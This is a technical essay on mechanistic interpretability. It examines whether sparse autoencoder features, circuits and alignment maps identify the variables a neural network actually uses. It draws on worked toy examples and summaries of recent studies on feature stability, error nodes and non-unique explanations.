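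Loss recovered is more informative than reconstruction error about what the network does. But both measures test the sum of all the features, so neither can show whether any single feature is a variable the network uses.

### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes, and a smaller version is easy to check by hand. Suppose a layer represents a picture's colour (red or blue) and its shape (circle or square). Each of the four values has its own direction, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other three. If we write the layer's activation as the amounts of red, blue, circle and square, in that order, a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0).

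One possible dictionary has a feature for each attribute (red, blue, circle and square). Another has a feature for each pair (red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square). The pair directions must also have length 1, so "red circle" points along (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and needs an activity of √2 (about 1.41) to reproduce the original vector. The constant c is zero in both dictionaries.

| Input | Activation vector | Attribute dictionary | Pair dictionary |
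|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | red 1, circle 1 | red circle 1.41 |
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | red 1, square 1 | red square 1.41 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | blue 1, circle 1 | blue circle 1.41 |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | blue 1, square 1 | blue square 1.41 |
| Squared error on every input | | 0 | 0 |
| Summed activity on every input | | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct every input exactly. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the attributes and 1.41λ for the pairs, so training favours the pairs. A TopK dictionary limited to one active feature would also have to use the pairs, but with two active features it could use either.

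The error is zero, but we still don't know which features correspond to variables. If a later unit responds to anything red, colour is a variable, and the pair dictionary has split it between two features. If a later unit responds only to red circles, the pair might be the better description. The autoencoder trains only on this layer's activations, which could be identical in both cases.

The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of attributes. With ten colours and ten shapes there are 20 attributes but 100 pairs. Enlarging a dictionary can make room for all the pairs, so its features can become less like the attributes.

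More varied inputs could rule out the pairs. Suppose the layer also records how vivid the colour is, and a pale red circle produces 0.3 for red and 0.9 for circle. The attribute dictionary still reconstructs this exactly, but the pair dictionary cannot because each pair adds equal amounts of colour and shape. The closest it can get with "red circle" alone is 0.6 for each, which leaves a squared error of 0.18. Whether reconstruction can identify the right features therefore depends on how freely the real variables vary.

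### Recovering features from synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose. They picked 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each vector by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active per vector. They compared every true direction with the closest direction in each autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

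When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry in the BatchTopK dictionary.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. The features they found were nearly all among the most common.

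Rare features are easy to miss because they barely affect the average error. Suppose about 20 features of similar strength are active on each input. A feature that appears once in 10,000 inputs accounts for roughly 0.0005% of the variance. A dictionary could omit a thousand such features and lose only about half a percentage point of explained variance.

With only 71% of the variance explained, these dictionaries were visibly imperfect, but it matters more that four designs with the same score differed so much in what they had found. The same happened on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where a BatchTopK dictionary explained 89% of the variance, but the average true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 with its closest match. TopK explained 90% with fewer active features and had an average similarity of 0.64.

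Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage in the simple test did not carry over to real activations, where it did little better than the other designs when each was compared with random baselines. TopK's success in the simple test therefore doesn't settle which design to use on a language model.

### Random directions and untrained networks

A random baseline shows how much of a method's score comes from what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues used three such baselines for dictionaries. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed while the encoder learned. In the second, the encoder was random and fixed, apart from its activation thresholds, while the decoder learned. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder's directions started at random and could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

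They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on several tests. One test measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Another edits facts by replacing the activities of some features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The scores below are for BatchTopK with about 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B.

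| Dictionary | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary came close to the trained one on most measures. Its features were also nearly as easy to describe. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen dictionary and 90% for the trained one.

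Training clearly improves reconstruction, since dictionaries with completely random directions did much worse. The gap in explained variance was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made across models and layers. The gap was significant in only 21 comparisons for predicting concepts and 20 for editing facts.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point:

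new direction = 0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × feature direction

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the dictionary's directions. This rules out an exact match, but a direction could still match the feature closely enough to be useful.

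Their criticism of the fact-editing test holds up better. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.681. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a rejection of the method.

Researchers can also randomize the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. Although the random copies had learned nothing about language, in many settings their dictionaries had reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models and features that were about as easy to describe, especially in the larger models.

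A random network can produce describable features because it still starts with the same vector each time a given word appears. One feature from an untrained Pythia model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant sports shoes or people. A dictionary can detect such a word even in an untrained network. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random starting vector, the descriptions became almost useless.

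Heap and colleagues found that another measure, the number of different tokens that activate each feature, did separate trained from random networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. So the dictionaries did capture something the networks had learned in training, but the usual scores reflected little of it.

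### Training the same dictionary twice

If a network has one set of variables and dictionaries recover it, two training runs should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

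Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a small Pythia model shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the features that the dictionaries did not share looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Someone using only that dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the feature, but might never have found it using a different one.

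The amount of training data also matters, because a dictionary can learn to reconstruct activations fairly well before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the dictionaries trained on 5 million vectors came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction. But on Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK dictionaries shared only 2% of their features with the reference after 5 million vectors, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

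A looser comparison, which counts even poor matches, makes the disagreement seem smaller. For 67% of features in the 5-million dictionary, the encoder and decoder directions had the same best match in the reference. But some of the matched features had little in common. In a dictionary with the standard sparsity penalty, a feature for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

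Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in other runs, matching features by decoder direction alone. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in no more than 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

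Different runs placed the unstable features in roughly the same region of activation space but in different directions within it, so the features were not simply noise. The two-neuron network has a similar ambiguity, because the two products span the same plane as their sum and difference. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a plane and 80 others in general directions. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but a given feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The test shows how such instability can arise, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

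Within one design, better reconstruction sometimes came with less agreement.

| Design | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with fewer unstable features, so the trade-off between reconstruction and stability isn't inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance.

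Stability is a useful test, partly because it detects random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while many descriptions still scored well. But a stable feature can be wrong. In the colour-shape example, features for colour-shape pairs give the lowest penalty, so every successful run would find them, even if the network used colour and shape separately.

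### Splitting, merging and the case for larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

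A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features included some unlike any in a dictionary with 768, such as one for the phrase "make sure". Others were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, as "red circle" resembles both "red" and "circle".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that smaller dictionaries had found directly. But they accounted for only 55%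 of the variance in the directions, so the features were not just sums of these parts.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. A feature that can be divided isn't basic, but later layers may still depend on it. "Einstein" may be a variable that a network uses, much as water is a real substance although it consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

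The strongest reply is a proof in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that the features' directions don't overlap too much, and that every set of K features occurs together in sufficiently varied amounts. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2K active features on some inputs.

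The colour-shape example doesn't meet the second condition. Red and circle always appear in equal amounts, and no input is both red and blue, so the pair dictionary needs only one active feature instead of two. The pale red circle shows how the pair dictionary starts to lose this advantage when the amounts vary. The theorem explains when exact reconstruction can identify features, but nobody knows how closely a real language model meets its conditions.

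Real dictionaries are also inexact and probably too small. According to a second theorem for this case, a good enough dictionary will recover a feature that is sufficiently common compared with all the features it has no room for. If so, larger dictionaries should keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer features.

Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector that can be compared with others. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that picks the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the figure never exceeded 15%.

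They also found that splitting can reverse. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, it was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. In much larger dictionaries, a general "a" feature returned alongside the specific ones. When the smaller dictionaries could use more features at a time, the general feature did not disappear, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused its disappearance.

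These results and Paulo and Belrose's finding of less agreement between larger dictionaries can both be right, because a core of common features can persist while most of the rarer ones vary from run to run. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072.

The study gives good evidence that many dictionary features are not accidents of one training run, but it did not test whether a network uses them. It examined the final vectors of embedding models, so it offers less direct evidence about the intermediate steps of a chatbot. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45°. Two features would rarely be that close by chance in thousands of dimensions, but they may still differ in important ways.

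### What the leftover contains

The size of the leftover vector h − ĥ gives little information about what it contains. It may contain features that the dictionary is too small to include. Leask and colleagues found an example in a "make sure" feature that a larger dictionary had and a smaller one lacked. The smaller dictionary's average squared error was 2.70 on texts where the feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Looking at where the error is unusually large can therefore help researchers find a missing feature.

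Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions can leave an error, however. Suppose a single feature is present in amount a. With the standard penalty, the autoencoder chooses the activity z that minimizes

(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2. If a is 1 and λ is 0.2, the activity is 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is left out of the reconstruction. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage because they don't penalize the size of an activity.

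Reconstruction error may come from a missing variable, from slightly wrong directions, or from variables that don't fit the dictionary's assumptions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A large error means that the account is incomplete or inaccurate, but researchers have to investigate further to learn whether a variable is missing.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

To explain a particular answer, researchers have to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a method for doing this that replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with a more interpretable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. Multilayer perceptrons are blocks of neurons that process each token position separately. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts these blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input.

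The result is a graph for one prompt. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature affects the others and the final answer. Since the substitute isn't perfect, the graph also needs error nodes, each containing the difference between what the original block produced and what the substitute predicted at one layer and token position. Adding these differences back makes the graph's total match the original model on that prompt. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method doesn't explain where the differences came from.

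The pale red circle shows how this accounting works, even though it involves copying activations rather than predicting a block's output. The layer contains 0.3 of red and 0.9 of circle, and the pair dictionary reconstructs it as 0.6 of each. Suppose a later unit simply reads the amount of red:

0.6 from the "red circle" feature − 0.3 from the error node = 0.3

The total is always correct because the error node makes up any difference. Anyone who ignored the error node would think the picture contained twice as much red as it does. Its size is a useful warning here, since it cancels half of the feature's contribution. On the original red circle, which has equal amounts of colour and shape, the same feature would leave an error of zero and so give no warning.

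*circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, calculates the direct effect of every active feature and every error node. The essay *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that error nodes often account for a significant share of the influence on an answer, particularly for complicated or unusual prompts. Error nodes have no labels and the method doesn't divide them into parts, so a graph can look complete while an important step is hidden inside one.

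A large error node is a reason to look for something researchers have missed, as Needham's missing phosphate was, but they can still be wrong when the error is small, as Harden and Young were with their balanced equation.

Researchers can catch such a mistake by intervening on the features, which circuit-tracer also allows. If the "red circle" feature carried all the red in the pale picture, setting it to zero would leave the later unit with no red. But if the error node stays in place, the unit receives −0.3, an amount of red that no picture produces.

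## When several sets of variables pass the same tests

Intervening on a network can show that an explanation of it is wrong, but several explanations may fit the results of every intervention a researcher tries. An explanation is unique under a given standard if it is the only one that meets that standard. Statisticians call the corresponding property of a model identifiability, which means that the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one value for each parameter.

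In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers often write as if they do, announcing that they have found "the circuit" for a task, meaning the units and connections that carry it out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this wording among common claims that go beyond their evidence, because other circuits in the same network may produce the same outputs.

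### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into two parts, an algorithm and the location of each of its variables in the network. Researchers can look for either part first.

In a circuit-first search, researchers find a sub-network that gives the right outputs by itself, then work out what its units compute. In an algorithm-first search, they write down a candidate algorithm and use interchange interventions to test which units match its variables. Two explanations of the same behaviour count as conflicting if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

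### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The small network with h₁ and h₂ computes the same function with one hidden layer. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was still small enough to search exhaustively.

They began with the circuits, deleting units and connections in every possible combination and running what remained as its own network. In 85 cases, that network made no errors. They then tried to read each remaining unit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into low and high values.

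There is often more than one place to make this cut. In the small network, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it a detector for "at least one input is on", and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it a detector for "both are on". The interpretation must also work for the next layer, which rules out the second cut. If h₁ and h₂ both meant "both are on", they would have the same values for no inputs as for one input, so they would not determine the output. With a second hidden layer, more cuts meet this requirement, and the choices multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

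For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to match these to the network's units with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm.

Both searches were repeated on many networks trained on simple logic gates, with the hidden layers widened from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are also too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

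Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, probably because they had fewer spare units. The number fell as gates were added, up to four, and then showed no clear change. Training the networks more precisely helped only a little. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

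The largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. The researchers could not search all of it, so they searched from the first three-unit layer onwards and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these can be combined with the unmodified earlier layers to form a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. But the part they searched has only ten units, about as many as the exclusive-or network, so the result is weaker evidence about large networks than the full network's size suggests.

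Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks and tasks differ drastically from language models, and that the problem might not carry over to them. But they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Twelve neurons in a language model

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative neuron circuits in three small language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions with an unstated middle step. In one about *The Lion King*, the middle step is Simba and the answer is Scar.

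For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the middle step. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all and found that one to eight neurons were enough.

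In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model slightly favoured the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly favoured it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

The study shows that different groups of neurons can cause the same change. This is a weaker result than finding several complete explanations of how the model answers the question. Activations from an unrelated question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disruption alone.

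### Renamed accounts and real rivals

Méloux and colleagues count some explanations as different even though they differ only in wording. For a second exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas on their list and found perfect matches for four of them.

| Formula, in words | Perfect matches |
|---|---|
| Not both, and at least one | 2 |
| Not (both or neither) | 2 |
| Not (both or neither), and at least one | 4 |
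| Not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

The first two formulas are equivalent step by step, because "neither" is "at least one" with 0 and 1 swapped. Their matches also use the same units. The last two formulas are related in the same way, so the 12 matches reduce to six.

Those six still differ. Two of them place "at least one" in a single first-layer unit and leave out another unit that would work equally well. The other four use both units, plus one in the second layer.

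Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a representation divided into blocks, with one concept computed from each block. They proved that one can rewrite the values inside a block in any reversible way, and move the blocks' contents to new positions, without damaging any account built on those blocks. Any other reversible change damages at least one such account, though it may leave others intact.

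Their example of a damaging change has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Replace them with

y₁ = x₁ exclusive-or x₂
y₂ = x₂

This loses no information, but x₁ now depends on both new variables. Setting x₁ to 0 also becomes strange, because it means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of giving either new variable a fixed value.

The sum and difference in the two-neuron network similarly mix the products a×c and b×c. Whether we describe the layer by the sum and difference or by the two products, we get the right output for every possible state of the layer, so no experiment on it can rule out only one of these descriptions. They differ only in which changes count as changing a single variable.

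Two explanations are real rivals if they predict different results for some input or intervention. "Add a and b, then multiply by c" is a real rival to the two products, because swaps between inputs with different values of c refute it. Researchers can settle such a conflict by experiment if they think of the right one.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

An alignment map is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher lets some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables, swaps their values between inputs, and converts the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given four further conditions:

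1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps, with a unit to spare in each layer.

The match is perfect for every intervention that uses values from real runs.

The two-neuron network shows how the proof works. Suppose it receives only the inputs (3, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 5), and we test the false hypothesis that it adds a and b first. We number the inputs 1 and 2, and the map sets both new coordinates to the input's number. The first coordinate can stand for a+b because the input's number determines that sum, and the second is a spare.

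| State | New coordinates | Activations | Network output | Hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: 3, 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6 and 8 | 14 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Input 2: 1, 2, 5 | 2, 2 | 5 and 10 | 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Input 1 with a+b from input 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5 and 4.5 | 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Input 2 with a+b from input 1 | 1, 2 | 10.5 and 24.5 | 35 | 7 × 5 = 35 |

No ordinary run produces the coordinates (2, 1) or (1, 2), so the map can convert them into any activations not already assigned. For the table, whoever built the map chose activations that add up to what the false hypothesis predicts, so that hypothesis gets a perfect score.

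The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Real inputs produce only a countable set of activation vectors, which leaves infinitely many others free to produce each output. The second condition also matters, because if the two-neuron network had to handle the input 6, 8, 1 as well, which gives the same activations as 3, 4, 2, no map could recover a+b from those activations.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from data. One task was to compare two pairs of objects, and they tested for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the two results. The algorithm's score dropped in the network's third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible maps. Flexible maps even reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

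Another experiment used the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, where untrained language models had already matched an algorithm perfectly. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect score throughout, even before the first step. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not guarantee the high scores from before the model learned it.

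However, the learned maps scored low when the test sentences used names absent from their training data. A map that has memorized answers has none for new names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can reveal memorization. One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first item and does the rest in a single step, also scored near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were too small for it.

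### What linear maps buy and assume

A linear map cannot store a table of answers. Fixing its directions fixes the result of every swap, so the results cannot be adjusted one at a time. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as expected if the score measures something the network has learned.

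However, a linear map misses any variable the network stores in a non-linear form. A flexible map might find such a variable, but might equally appear to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they compare brains with computational models, and Geiger and colleagues note that some consider linear maps too permissive and others too strict.

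Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that simple rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. Adding another linear step made the maps more flexible but also more likely to connect unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Linear maps don't guarantee a single answer either. Going from the two products to their sum and difference is a linear change. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations even though they used only groups of units and no rotations.

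### Choosing the smallest account

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, which for circuits usually means the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that "smallest" has several meanings. Their example has six nodes, and the output is the exclusive-or of them all:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ exclusive-or x₂
v₆ = x₂ exclusive-or x₂, which is always 0

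Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is simply x₂. Each circuit below also outputs x₂ on every input.

| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | There is a node whose removal breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single node breaks it |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it |
| v₁ | No working circuit has fewer nodes |

The usual search removes one node at a time for as long as the circuit keeps working. Hadad and colleagues prove that even a thorough version of this search guarantees only that the circuit meets the second sense. In this example, the search would remove v₆ and then stop, because removing any one of the other five nodes changes the output. The five-node circuit therefore meets the second sense too, and a researcher who ran the search correctly would not find that v₁ alone is enough.

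The third sense doesn't give a unique circuit either, since five circuits meet it: v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only the last sense gives a unique answer here, v₁ alone, and that answer is incomplete. Holding v₂ at 0 in the full network changes the output whenever x₁ is 1, which can't be predicted from a circuit that contains only v₁.

Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They ask why one extra node should be enough to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between explanations that make the same predictions, but it is poor evidence about which is true when two explanations actually disagree.

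### Accounting for the whole network

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must cover every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. In the six-node example, this rules out both v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄, because the output depends on the nodes each omits. The short description "v₁ passes on x₂, and the other five nodes cancel out" still meets the standard, and it correctly implies that disturbing any of the five would spoil the cancellation.

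This standard works well for explanations that conflict because each ignores part of the network. It doesn't help choose between the products and the sum and difference, because the sum and difference cover their layer just as fully. It also doesn't rule out unrestricted alignment maps, which already convert every activation in every layer.

No one can yet explain everything a language model does, so researchers have to compare partial explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the formal definition of a match between an algorithm and a network is all-or-nothing, so it provides no way to rank two algorithms that nearly match.

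### Combining different tests

Another suggestion is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Yavuz gives an example of why this helps. A small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for reworded questions and new ones.

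These neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and almost nothing changed when Yavuz replaced them with activations from a different question. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that the signal carried information about a particular city. Without this test, someone might have concluded that the neurons held facts about capitals.

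Tests are most useful together when they can go wrong in different ways, so an explanation that passes both patching and probing is safer than one that passes the same test twice. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Patching assumes that the new values do not activate an otherwise unused pathway, and probing assumes that the information is in a few neurons or a small region of activation space.

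More tests can rule out competing explanations, but they can't guarantee that only one will remain. They also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same result for every possible test.

### Accepting several accounts

Perhaps the explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. Physicists describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of networks, in which any explanation is acceptable if it lets us predict and control the network well enough for the purpose.

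This works for the two products and their sum and difference, since anyone can translate a prediction from one description into the other. It works less well for v₁ and the pair v₂, v₄. Both circuits predict every output when no one intervenes on the network. But holding v₁ at 0 makes the full network output 0 whatever the inputs are, and the circuit based on v₂ and v₄ fails to predict this because it leaves out v₁.

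The pragmatic reply is sound when the accounts really do predict and control equally well, but researchers usually know only that the accounts did so on the tests already run. The reply also conflicts with the standard of faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, which would exclude many of the rival accounts no matter how well they predict.

### Conditions that leave one answer

Some recent results recover a single answer by assuming more about the system. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) does this without requiring a proposed algorithm first. The paper assumes that the measured variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Many neurons can then share the same causes and effects because they feed into, or respond to, the same factor.

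This alone still allows several sets of factors, so an additional "anchor" condition requires each factor to have one measured variable that influences only that factor and one that only that factor influences. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are. If the anchors exist, the factors are unique apart from simple changes such as renaming or rescaling.

The two-neuron network meets half of this condition if we treat the products a×c and b×c as the factors. The input a affects only a×c, and b affects only b×c. But the single output depends on both products, so neither has an effect of its own. If the next layer had one unit that depended only on a×c and another that depended only on b×c, the condition would hold, and the sum and difference would no longer be an equally good choice.

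Saulus and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems with known factors and examined what it found in a network trained on arithmetic. To rely on it for a language model, researchers would need evidence that the model's variables have anchors. A complete record of activations doesn't provide that evidence by itself, because whether variables have anchors depends on what influences what.

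## Whether the network's own parts are already the right variables

If a network's neurons were already the right variables, researchers would not have to choose between rival sets. A complete record gives the value of every neuron, so they would only have to work out what each one does. Early studies found many neurons that matched recognizable concepts, but other neurons seemed to mix unrelated ones, and by about 2023 much of the field had turned to sparse dictionaries instead. According to *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognizable patterns on average. Several studies published in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

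### What a neuron adds

The neurons of a language model sit in its multilayer perceptron blocks. In the Llama and Qwen models, which most of the new studies use, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the vector it receives. Call them g, the gate, and u:

activation = g × σ(g) × u

The function σ(g) is close to 0 when g is very negative and close to 1 when g is very positive. With g = 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u = 3 and about −5.3 when u = −3. With g = −6, the activation is close to zero for both values of u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w, and the block adds the results from all its neurons to the vector for that token position.

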